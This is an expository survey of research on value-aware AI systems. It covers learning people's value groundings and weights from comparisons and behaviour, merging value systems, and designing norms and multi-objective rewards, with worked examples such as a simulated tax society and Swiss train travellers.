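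To learn what someone values, a program needs their comparisons of options on a single value as well as their overall choices. Suppose Ana always takes the direct train. She may care a great deal about comfort, or she may care about punctuality and think direct trains are more reliable. If she also says which trains she finds comfortable, a program can work out how far comfort explains her choices.

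A 2020 consultation in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân produced data for both the list of values and their weights. Residents divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices in writing. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) describes how the designers read these explanations and picked out the five values that residents mentioned most: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. Language models can now help with this reading.

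A method by Siebert and colleagues then estimated each resident's ranking of the five values. It uses a table of which values are relevant to which policies, and scores each value by adding up the points the resident gave to the policies that value is relevant to. Suppose a resident gives 30, 40, 10 and 20 points to the first four policies. If nature is relevant to the first, second and fourth, it scores 30 + 40 + 20 = 90.

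This method needs residents' written reasons as well as their points. The starting table marks cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six policies, so cost-effectiveness would score 100 for every resident, however they divided their points. The program therefore uses the reasons to correct the table for each resident. If someone supports battery storage and gives cooperation as the reason, the program links storage to cooperation and removes its link to cost-effectiveness. It also uses the reasons to break ties between values.

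In *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, Liscio argues that nobody can estimate value preferences without justifications in natural language, and that people construct these preferences while making a decision. On that view, learned weights describe one decision and may not apply to the next. Schwartz, by contrast, expects a person's basic priorities to be stable.

### Learning a grounding from comparisons

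To learn a grounding, a program needs to turn comparisons such as "this route is more sustainable than that one" into scores. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two:

P(e beats e′) = exp A(e) / (exp A(e) + exp A(e′))

A(e) is the score of option *e* on one value. The probability depends only on the difference between the two options' scores. In the earlier driving example, the city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and the motorway scores −2.1. The difference of 0.3 gives the city route a probability of 0.57. On sustainability, the city route scores −2.0 and the motorway −1.2, so the city route's probability is 0.31.

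Learning reverses this calculation, inferring the scores from a person's answers. The program starts with arbitrary scores and calculates the probability of the person's answer. It then adjusts the scores to reduce a *loss*, the negative logarithm of that probability. If two routes have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Raising the preferred route's score by 1 increases the probability to 0.73 and reduces the loss to 0.31.

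With a single yes-or-no answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two routes' scores grows, so the answer shows which route is better but not by how much. A weighted sum requires the size of the gap, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) use graded answers. If the answer for the two routes is 0.57 instead of "city", the loss is lowest when the gap is about 0.3, which is the correct size.

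Few people could say that one route beats another by 0.57. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each route and using the ratings in the formula instead of the scores. Ratings of 4 and 3 on a five-point scale then give 0.73. But someone with the same opinion might answer 8 and 6 on a ten-point scale, which gives 0.88. The length of the scale, and how freely people use its ends, would affect the size of the difference the program calculates.

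Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that a program trained on precise graded answers recovers the true scores of the routes it has compared, up to a constant, if a chain of comparisons connects them all. The constant never changes which route has the higher weighted sum. The proof doesn't cover routes outside the comparisons. If the score is a simple weighted sum of a route's features, however, very little data can be enough. With three features, such as time, fuel and speed, the program needs comparisons among only four well-chosen routes.

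### Learning weights from behaviour

Researchers can learn something about people's priorities from how they act, without having to ask them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by looking for a reward function (a set of scores for actions in different situations) under which the observed behaviour would be the best choice.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that this problem has many solutions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate it with someone who always chooses action *a* over *b* and *c*. All three of these reward functions are consistent with that behaviour:

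| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reward function 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reward function 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third one fits because it makes every action equally good. The difference between the other two matters when *a* is unavailable, for example because a road has closed. A navigation program would then recommend *b* under reward function 1 and *c* under reward function 2, and the driver's past trips cannot show which is right.

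For this reason, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn groundings from comparisons, which can include options nobody would choose. They use behaviour only to estimate the weights. With the groundings fixed, the program has to find one number per value instead of a score for every action.

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

Their model is a *Markov decision process*, a standard way to describe a series of decisions. It consists of the possible situations, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. At each step, it gives a separate reward for each value instead of the usual single reward. It includes norms only through their effects, such as the chance that a violation leads to a penalty.

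The model assumes that a journey's score on a value is the sum of its steps' scores, and that a person's value system is a weighted sum with no negative weights. It also assumes that people choose the actions that best fit their value systems, with other considerations only breaking ties.

One algorithm trains a neural network for each value on graded comparisons. The other estimates a person's weights as follows:

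1. Start with arbitrary weights and combine the separate rewards into one.
2. Calculate how someone with this reward would behave, assuming that better actions are more likely but not certain.
3. Compare how often this simulated person and the real one would take each action in each situation.
4. Change the weights to reduce the difference, and repeat.

The first test simulates a high-rise fire with 1,200 possible situations. The values are professionalism (following good firefighting practice) and proximity (saving as many lives as possible whatever the risk). Evacuating people from a severe fire promotes proximity but may violate professionalism because it endangers the firefighter. Over 50 actions, firefighters who cared only about proximity averaged 4.26 on professionalism and 3.51 on proximity, while those who cared only about professionalism averaged 4.89 on professionalism and 2.91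 on proximity.

The program learned the groundings from 10,000 comparisons per value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues then checked them on 1,000 random pairs of action sequences, using six sets of weights. The learned groundings agreed with the true ones on 98.7% to 99.5% of the pairs. The second algorithm recovered all six sets of weights to within 0.002.

The second test uses a 714-segment part of Shanghai's road network. Drivers care about sustainability (low fuel consumption), comfort (low speed) and efficiency (short travel time). The learned groundings agreed with the true ones on every pair. This task was easier because the model received fuel, discomfort and time as inputs and only had to learn which one belonged to each value.

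The weights were harder to recover. For all ten simulated value systems, the program learned to choose the same routes as the original driver, apart from ties, but its weights were sometimes clearly different from the driver's.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 99.2% |
| 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.29, 0.67, 0.05 | 99.6% |
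| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel. Drivers who want to save time therefore often take the same routes as drivers who want to save fuel, so the program can move weight between the two values without changing its predictions.

The wrong weights would matter in a city where time and fuel are less closely related. Suppose a steep short cut scores 1.0 on fuel and 0.4 on time, where lower is better, while a flat road scores 0.2 and 0.5, and the two are equally comfortable. The driver in the last row gives fuel no weight, so she would take the short cut. The learned weights give the short cut a total of 0.15 × 1.0 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.33, compared with 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 0.26 for the flat road, so the program would send her along the flat road.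 It would also tell her, wrongly, that she cares about sustainability. That would be a failure even if the program chose the correct routes, because a value-aware system has to explain behaviour as well as predict it.

Both tests were also easier than a real application would be. The simulated people followed the model's assumptions exactly, and the comparisons came from the true scores rather than from human experts. When estimating weights, the program had access to each simulated person's complete decision rule. With real drivers, it would have to estimate their habits from a limited number of trips.

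Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far the results apply to real data, and that experts' comparisons will be scarce. They also note that people in multicultural societies may not share a grounding, and that one set of weights cannot represent a driver who normally prefers speed but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas. If the data are biased, the program could learn to connect a value with an irrelevant feature.

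### What 388 train travellers revealed

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) had already tried a related method on real choices, though these were single decisions rather than sequences. They used a Swiss dataset in which 388 people each chose between two train routes nine times, making 3,492 choices in total. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains).

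The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They also wrote the groundings. A faster route counted as more time-efficient, a cheaper one as more cost-efficient, and one with both fewer changes and a shorter headway as more comfortable. If a route had only one of those two advantages, the researchers left the comfort comparison to the program.

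The program learned groundings and weights together, but gave priority to *coherence*, the share of single-value comparisons that its groundings get right. Coherence reached 100% for every value in all ten runs, so the program recovered the researchers' definitions. This doesn't show that travellers agreed about what comfort means. Nobody asked them, so the data didn't record whether anyone thought of comfort as, say, a quiet seat.

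With one value system for everybody, the program correctly represented 80.7% of choices on average. But it put 99% of the weight on comfort, which would mean that Swiss travellers hardly care about time or money. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this is an artefact. In 28% of the comparisons, the definition of comfort did not determine which route was more comfortable, so the program could score the routes in whatever way best predicted people's choices. Its comfort network also received travel time and cost as inputs, so in those cases the comfort scores could partly reflect how fast or cheap a route was.

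The artefact is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even if the program predicted all of those unlabelled choices correctly, it must have predicted about (0.807 − 0.28) / 0.72 = 73% of the others correctly, and in those choices comfort had the meaning the researchers gave it.

Additional experiments in the same study show how much the results depend on the way the program balances predictions against definitions. All four of these methods used one model for the whole society:

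| Method | Choices represented | Agreement with the researchers' definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Learn groundings first, then weights | 75.0% | 100% |
| Learn both together, with strict priority for groundings | 80.7% | 100% |
| Learn both together, with weak priority for groundings | 89.5% | Time 64%, cost 90%, comfort 95% |
| Learn one overall score without values | 96.4% | About 50% or lower |

The last row shows that a model without named values represented far more choices. Some of that advantage may not be real, because a flexible network can memorise accidents in the data, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe no test on choices held out from training. When groundings had weak priority, comfort received 50% of the weight, instead of 99%, while cost received 35% and time 15%. An engineer's estimate of how much travellers care about comfort would therefore partly reflect a training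 setting.

The first two methods follow the researchers' definitions equally well but differ by almost six percentage points. They can differ because coherence fixes only the order of the options, so the program can set the distances between them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give an example with two values. Option 1 scores (1, 0), option 2 scores (0, 1), and option 3 lies between them on both values. Someone ranks the options in the order 1, 2, 3. If option 3 scores (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the ranking. If it scores (0.3, 0.7), no weights can produce that ranking, because placing option 1 above option 2 requires more weight on the first value, and placing option 2 above option 3 requires more weight on the second.

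Learning both parts together avoids such dead ends by letting people's overall choices influence the grounding. This improves predictions, but the grounding is then no longer independent evidence of what a value means.

### Finding groups of travellers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues then let the program divide the travellers into groups that share a grounding but have different weights. It assigns each person to the value system that best predicts their choices, retrains each system on its members, and repeats. It occasionally makes random changes to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

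To compare solutions, they use this score:

score = conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

Representativeness is the average share of each person's choices that their group's value system correctly predicts. Conciseness is the share of choices on which the two most similar value systems differ. With three groups, representativeness was 0.845 and conciseness was 0.429. The score is conciseness divided by one minus representativeness, or 0.429 / 0.155 ≈ 2.77.

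Two groups scored higher than three, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose three because two groups represented only 81.5% of choices, hardly better than one. The program always used as many groups as they allowed, up to twelve, so it couldn't be used to decide the number.

| Main value | Travellers | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Choices represented | On business | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
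| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |
| Everyone | 388 | | 84.5% | 9% | 8% |

Using three value systems instead of one increased the share of choices represented from 80.7% to 84.5%, which is about 130 more choices, or one for every three travellers. Some improvement would be likely even if everyone had the same priorities, because the program assigns each person whichever of the three systems best fits their nine choices.

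The purpose of people's trips is better evidence that the groups are real, since the program did not use it during training. The link between business travel and time is convincing, because about 20 of the roughly 35 business travellers were in the group that cares most about time, which contained less than a quarter of all travellers. The link between shopping and cost is weaker. Shoppers were twice as common in the cost group as overall, but there were only about six of them in it (16% of 38 people), and most shoppers were in the comfort group. The cost group also had lower incomes and fewer cars, which may explain its priorities better than shopping does.

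Even the link with business travel has two possible explanations. Business travellers may care more about time than other people do, or their employers may be paying for the ticket. In the second case, the program has recorded a fact about the trip as a fact about the person's values.

### Merging value systems into one

A program that serves a whole group may need a single value system. The obvious method is to average the members' weights. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, treat averaging as one case of a more general method. It looks for the consensus that minimises this distance:

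distance = (sum of wᵢ × |xᵢ − c|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here xᵢ is person *i*'s number for a value, *c* is the consensus, and wᵢ is that person's influence. The sum runs over all people and values. Lera-Leri and colleagues apply the method separately to people's groundings and to their priorities.

The setting *p* determines how much large disagreements count. With *p* = 1, the consensus is the median when everyone has equal influence. With *p* = 2, it is the mean. As *p* approaches infinity, only the largest disagreement counts, so the consensus lies halfway between the two extremes. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first case utilitarian, meaning the greatest total utility, and the last egalitarian, meaning maximum fairness.

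Suppose three neighbours have to decide on security cameras for their building. Ana gives security a weight of 0.2, Ben 0.3 and Carla 1.0, with the rest going to privacy. They agree on how each option scores for security and privacy, in that order: no cameras (0, 1), a camera at the front door (0.55, 0.55) and cameras on every floor (1, 0).

| Rule | Weight of security | No cameras | Front door | Every floor |
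|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (median) | 0.3 | **0.70** | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| *p* = 2 (mean) | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.55** | 0.50 |
| *p* = ∞ (midpoint) | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.55 | **0.60** |

Each rule leads to a different decision. More surprisingly, the names of the rules don't describe their results. By the neighbours' own weights, the options are worth the following to each of them:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Total |
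|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Front door | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.65 |
| Every floor | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The front-door camera has the highest total utility and is best for whoever is worst off. Yet the "utilitarian" rule chooses no cameras, and the "egalitarian" rule chooses cameras on every floor, leaving Ana with 0.20. Both rules measure how far the consensus *weights* are from each person's weights, which can differ from how satisfied people are with the decision. An engineer who wants the greatest total utility or the fairest result should compare the options directly.

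Lera-Leri and colleagues (2024) applied the method to 795 residents from the Dutch energy consultation. At *p* = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first, and the other three values tied behind them. At *p* between 2 and 10, cost-effectiveness came first and nature second. At *p* = ∞, all five values tied with an average position of 3.

The extremes were even less informative about which values were relevant to which policies. For *p* = 1, the consensus was that no value was relevant to any policy, because no link had majority support. For *p* = ∞, every link got 0.5, because at least one person had made it and at least one had not. Only the mean preserved useful detail, such as the fact that 45% of residents connected leadership with letting the municipality take charge.

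The other case uses survey data from 34 European countries on religiosity and permissiveness. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of its people who call religion important in their lives, and everyone else counts as preferring permissiveness. When countries are weighted by population, the consensus for religiosity is 0.444 with *p* = 1, 0.495 with *p* = 2, 0.521 with *p* = 3 and 0.580 with *p* = ∞. The same survey data therefore produce a consensus that switches from permissiveness to religiosity between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3.

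The last figure depends on only two countries. It is the midpoint between the highest share, Georgia's 0.94, and the lowest, Czechia's 0.22. The other 32 countries' shares could change to anything within that range without affecting the result, and population no longer matters. Lera-Leri and colleagues present the European case as an illustration of the method, not a finding about European values. They advise decision-makers to plot how the consensus changes with *p* before choosing a setting, which can reveal that a decision depends on the setting but not which setting is right.

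### Keeping several value systems side by side

The method in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* allows separate groups to reach their own agreements instead of forcing everyone into one consensus. Each person is represented by a software agent and has a limit on how far they are willing to move from their own groundings and weights. The agents repeatedly adjust their groundings and weights towards those of similar agents, while also being pulled back towards their original views. Two agents disconnect if the distance between them exceeds the stricter of their limits. Agents that remain connected end up with a shared value system.

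People resist changing their ratings more strongly on values they care about more. In the paper's example, two friends both rate a private car 3 out of 7 for safety, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. Resistance is calculated as (size of change / (1 − weight))². For a move from 3 to 4, it is (1 / 0.4)² = 6.25 for the first friend and (1 / 0.7)² ≈ 2.04 for the second.

The researchers tested the method on 876 participants from the Dutch consultation. Depending on the limits, it produced 45, 8, 3 or 1 groups. The strictest limits produced one large group and many much smaller ones, often of a single person. With eight groups, making the municipality a major energy supplier ranked first for one group and last for another. A single average would not show this conflict.

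The paper reports that people's utilities were substantially higher than with the single-consensus method. But utility here measures how close the agreed numbers are to a person's own, and dividing people into more like-minded groups will usually bring those numbers closer. The researchers also set everyone's limits from the distances between participants, without asking how far each person was willing to concede, so it was the researchers who chose between 3 groups and 45.

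The limits are meant to keep each group's decisions close to those its members would make alone, but they restrict only the numbers, and a small change in a weight can change a decision. For the three neighbours, raising the weight of security from 0.44 to 0.46 changes the choice from no cameras to one at the front door.

Separate value systems work well when different people can get different outcomes. A travel app can recommend fast trains to one group and cheap trains to another without merging their priorities. The paper suggests that the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas if people with similar values live near one another. It also suggests using the groups to target electoral campaigns, which would use people's values to influence them rather than represent them.

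The method could put Ana and Ben in one group that wants no cameras and Carla in another that wants them on every floor. This grouping would describe their disagreement accurately, but the three neighbours share a building, so they cannot separate and must make one decision.

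## Choosing norms and actions that promote the values

Neighbours who agree on how much security and privacy matter still need rules about matters such as who may watch the recordings from a front-door camera. The field's main claim is that a norm is aligned with a value to the extent that its outcomes score well on that value. Sierra (2025), in *Machines that now what matters*, calls norms the main mechanism for promoting values. People who run an online platform usually can't control the programs others connect to it, but they can set rules, penalties and incentives that apply to every program.

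### Scoring a norm by the futures it leads to

Sierra and colleagues treat a norm as something that changes the effects of actions. Without taxes, receiving a salary of €2,000 adds €2,000 to a worker's money. Under a 20% income tax, the same action adds €1,600. A *path* is a series of such steps from one state of the world to the next. The degree of alignment between norm *n* and value *v* is the average preference over all the steps of all the paths that are possible under the norm:

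alignment(n, v) = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every step of every path) / (total number of steps)

Prf(s, s′) is the graded preference defined earlier, positive when an agent prefers the new state s′ to s. Suppose a tax allows two paths, each with two steps. The preferences are 0.4 and 0.2 on one path, and 0.1 and −0.3 on the other. The tax's alignment is the average of these four preferences, 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. If another tax scores −0.1, the *relative alignment* of the first tax is 0.2. These figures are for one agent, and another agent may have different preferences. Most worlds have too many paths to check, so Sierra and colleagues propose taking a random sample of paths with a fixed length.

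The formula weights every path equally, however unlikely. If the better future in the example happens 90% of the time, the average should be 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.26 instead of 0.1. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding probabilities where they are known. Probabilities matter most for fines, because a fine works largely by making violations rarer.

In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir weight each path by its probability. They represent a set of rules by giving every action in every situation a number, which is 0 if the action is forbidden, 1 if it is obligatory and in between if it is permitted. They also use this number as the probability that someone takes the action, so the calculation assumes that people follow the rules.

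### A society with taxes and tax evaders

Montes and Sierra turn the claim into a procedure for designing norms and demonstrate it on a simulated society of 200 people, ten of whom always try to evade tax.

1. **Choose the variables that describe the state.** Each person has an amount of wealth, which starts at a random level between 0 and 100, and belongs to one of five equal groups, from the poorest fifth to the richest.
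2. **Write norms with adjustable numbers.** One norm sets a tax rate for each fifth. Another divides the common fund, which grows by 5% each round, among the fifths. The other two set the chance of catching an evader (at most 50%) and the fine.
3. **Write a function for each value.** Both functions run from −1 to 1.
4. **Search for the numbers that give the best score.** For each candidate set of norms, the program simulates 500 runs of ten rounds and averages the scores of the final states.
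5. **Analyse the result,** then revise the norms or functions if necessary.

The functions for the two values are:

equality = 1 − 2 × Gini index

fairness = 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest fifth) − 1

Montes and Sierra also combine the values by multiplying the two scores, with a correction that keeps the product negative when both scores are negative. They search for the best numbers with a genetic algorithm, which starts with 100 random sets of norms, blends the numbers of the more successful ones and repeats this over many generations.

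| | Tuned for equality | Tuned for fairness | Tuned for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest fifth (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest fifth (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 |
| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% | 31% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% |
| Score on the target | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

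The equality score of 0.95 corresponds to a Gini index of 0.025, compared with 0.33 at the start. The fairness score of 0.93 means that, on average, between nine and ten of the ten evaders end up in the poorest fifth. Montes and Sierra's search stops as soon as a candidate scores above 0.9, so other settings might score higher than the norms they call optimal. The exact tax rates therefore don't mean much.

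The norms tuned for fairness show how far a grounding can depart from its value. They take up to 72% from the richer groups, where uncaught evaders accumulate, and give the largest share of the fund to the middle fifth. The poorest fifth pays almost nothing but also receives almost nothing, which prevents evaders who have fallen into it from recovering. That group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 law-abiding people are kept poor too. Each of them receives about a twentieth of what a person in the middle fifth does. The fairness function measures only where the evaders are, so the treatment of these law-abiding people does not affect the result.

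The tax society has only 12 adjustable numbers. Montes and Sierra expect larger societies to need more computing power, but they haven't worked out how much. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that a related task, deriving norms from labelled records of behaviour, is NP-complete, so exact methods may become impractically slow as the problem grows. The paper suggests looking for approximate norms instead.

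### Which norm does the work?

The search returns a set of norms without showing how much each one contributes. To find out, Montes and Sierra use the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. The program adds the norms one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages the results over every possible order.

Suppose the fairness score is −0.6 without norms, −0.2 with detection alone and 0.4 with both detection and a fine. A fine alone leaves it at −0.6, because nobody gets caught. If detection comes first, it adds 0.4 and the fine adds 0.6. If the fine comes first, it adds nothing and detection adds 1.0. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.7 for detection and 0.3 for the fine, which add up to the total gain of 1.0.

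In the tax society, a missing norm takes a baseline setting: no tax, equal shares of the fund, no detection or no fine.

| Norm | Credit for equality | Credit for fairness | Credit for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax collection | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Reported total gain | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

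Tax collection gets most of the credit for equality. For fairness, redistribution matters about as much as detection and fines, even though it also affects people who pay their taxes. The credits in the last column add up to 0.83 instead of 0.88, a difference too large to be due to rounding, so at least one published figure must be wrong.

Montes and Sierra infer that wealth becomes more equal as soon as the state collects the taxes. This is doubtful, because the rates tuned for equality are nearly flat and a flat tax doesn't change the Gini index. Suppose two people have 20 and 80, which gives an index of 0.3. A 25% tax leaves them with 15 and 60, and the index is still 0.3. Paying each of them half of the revenue then brings them to 27.5 and 72.5, which lowers the index to 0.225.

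Redistribution scores only 0.03 because the program "removes" this norm by replacing the tuned shares with a baseline of equal shares, which are almost the same. A policymaker who took this score as proof that redistribution hardly matters could give the revenue to the rich and lose the whole effect.

A norm with a Shapley value of zero can still have an effect. Montes and Sierra prove that zero implies no effect only if adding a norm never lowers the score. They found that this condition holds for the norms tuned for equality but not for the other two sets. Tax collection, which gets 0.00 for the combined values, may therefore help in some combinations of norms and do harm in others.

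### Does fairness bring equality?

Montes and Sierra also test how norms tuned for one value perform on the other. They call a set of values *compatible* to degree *d* under some norms if every value scores at least *d*.

| Norms | Equality score | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Tuned for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Tuned for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Tuned for both, multiplied | 0.71 | 0.88 |
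| Tuned to raise the lower score | 0.74 | 0.74 |

When the norms are tuned for fairness, fairness and equality are compatible to degree 0.60. When they are tuned for equality, fairness has a negative score, and in the run that Montes and Sierra plot, most evaders become the richest people in the society. In a 2025 lecture, Sierra summarised the finding as fairness indirectly leading to equality, but not the other way around.

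The scores support this summary, but the changes from the starting point don't, because tuning for either value raises the other by a similar amount. Tuning for fairness raises equality by 0.26, from 0.34 without any norms to 0.60, and tuning for equality raises fairness by 0.31, from −0.59 to −0.28. The scores look asymmetric largely because fairness starts much lower, since only about a fifth of the evaders are in the poorest fifth at first. However, tuning for fairness achieves 43% of the possible gain in equality, while tuning for equality achieves 20% of the possible gain in fairness. All these figures depend on this society and these two functions, so they aren't evidence about fairness and equality in general.

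The last two rows of the table present a choice between equality and fairness. Maximising the lower score improves equality by 0.03 but lowers fairness by 0.14, and it splits the society into a richer and a poorer group, with all the evaders in the poorer one. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) optimises norms for several values as separate objectives and allows groups of agents to have different values. This leaves more of the choice to people, who can compare the trade-offs before anyone fixes a formula for combining the values.

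### Selecting norms from a list

Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, start from judgements of actions instead of simulated outcomes. For each value, people give an action two numbers from −1 to 1, one for how praiseworthy it is to do and one for how praiseworthy it is not to do. The program then calculates how far a norm promotes the value:

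- An obligation gets half the difference between the two numbers.
- A prohibition gets the same amount with the opposite sign.
- A permission gets a chosen fraction of what the obligation would get.

In one example, people find rubbish in their way. For civility, clearing it scores 0.8 and leaving it scores 0, so an obligation to clear it gets 0.4. For timeliness, clearing it scores −0.5 and leaving it scores 0.5, so the obligation gets −0.5. The society ranks civility above timeliness, which the program converts into weights of 2 and 1. The obligation's total is therefore 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. An obligation to clear all visible rubbish scores 0, and permission to kick rubbish aside scores −1, so the program chooses the obligation to clear what is in the way.

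The weights are a convention, because a ranking doesn't show how much more civility matters. Weights of 1.2 and 1 represent the same ranking, but they would give the chosen norm a score of 1.2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.02. The other two norms would also score below zero, so the program would select no norm.

With a longer list of norms, the program looks for the set with the highest total score, excluding sets in which norms conflict or one makes another redundant. Standard optimisation software can find the best set exactly, which Montes and Sierra's search does not guarantee. However, the total is the sum of the norms' individual scores, so a fine would get the same score with or without a norm for detecting violations, even though it has no effect without detection.

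Serramia and colleagues apply the method to answers from the 2017 European Values Study. As in the earlier European example, the share of people who call religion important gives the weight of religiosity, and everyone else counts towards permissiveness. To judge adoption by same-sex couples, they use each group's average answer when asked whether such couples are as good parents as other couples.

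| Country | Religious share | Religious people's judgement | Other people's judgement | Score for permitting adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Czech Republic | 0.22 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Albania | 0.72 | −0.64 | −0.58 | −0.62 |

The program recommends permitting both adoption by same-sex couples and justified divorce in Sweden and the Czech Republic, and prohibiting both in Albania. Serramia and colleagues conclude that the best norms depend on a society's values. But the program multiplies each group's average answer by the group's share of the population and adds the results, which gives the average answer of everyone surveyed. Sweden's 0.56, for example, is the average Swedish opinion of same-sex couples as parents, rescaled. The program would therefore have made the same recommendations without considering religiosity or permissiveness.

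The method recommends banning adoption by same-sex couples in Albania because the majority there disapproves of them as parents. Serramia and colleagues present this case only as an illustration, and they list the method's utilitarian character as one of its limitations.

### Rewards that make ethical behaviour the best strategy

Norms regulate many agents from outside, but an engineer who trains a single agent can build values into the rewards it learns from. Earlier researchers had done this, but Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a guarantee that the agent would learn to behave ethically. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), develops the approach further.

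The agent has one reward for its own goal and another for ethics. The ethical reward has a normative part, which penalises violations, and an evaluative part, which rewards praiseworthy actions. A way of behaving is *ethical-optimal* if it earns the highest possible ethical reward and, among the options that do so, achieves the most for the agent's own goal. The engineer combines the two rewards into one:

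total = own reward + *w* × ethical reward

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that the algorithm finds the smallest weight *w* for which every optimal way of behaving is also ethical-optimal. Suppose a delivery robot finds rubbish in its way and has three options.

| Behaviour | Own reward | Ethical reward | Total if *w* = 0.5 | Total if *w* = 1.1 |
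|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick it aside | 10 | 0 | **10** | 10 |
| Put it in a bin, then go straight on | 7 | 3 | 8.5 | **10.3** |
| Put it in a bin, then take a detour | 4 | 3 | 5.5 | 7.3 |

Going straight on after using the bin is ethical-optimal. It has the highest total only when 7 + 3*w* is greater than 10, which requires a weight *w* above 1. With a weight of 0.5, the robot learns to kick the rubbish aside.

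The guarantee covers only agents that learn an optimal behaviour. With a weight of 1.1, kicking the rubbish aside earns just 3% less than the best option, so a robot that stopped learning slightly early might still do it. A larger weight would widen the gap. The guarantee also assumes that the ethical reward is correct. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) observes that some methods in this area start from predefined moral values without addressing how to elicit and formalise them. If the designers forgot to penalise blocking a wheelchair ramp, the robot could block one and still count as ethical-optimal.

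Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to several values, ranked by priority, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*. Their simulated self-driving car learns to respect safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own goal), and it drives differently depending on the ranking. They also measure how much computation the guarantee requires as the number of values grows.

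| Method | What it chooses | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montes and Sierra | The numbers in a set of norms | A score estimated by simulation, not the best possible one | The value functions and the model of people's behaviour are right |
| Serramia and colleagues | Norms from a list | The highest total without conflicting or redundant norms | The list, judgements and weights are right, and effects add up |
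| Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues | The weight of an ethical reward | Every optimal behaviour is ethical-optimal | The ethical reward is right, and the agent learns an optimal behaviour |

### What a simulated norm leaves out

None of the three methods represents the mutual expectations that, in Bicchieri's account, lead people to follow a social norm. Montes and Sierra explicitly exclude norms that emerge from people's own behaviour and study only rules that an authority imposes.

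They describe such rules as changing incentives, but their tax society doesn't test even that. The ten evaders try to avoid paying in every round, whether the fine is 56% or 77%, and the other 190 people always pay, so fines take money from evaders without deterring anyone. Montes and Sierra left out decision-making to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on how people decide.

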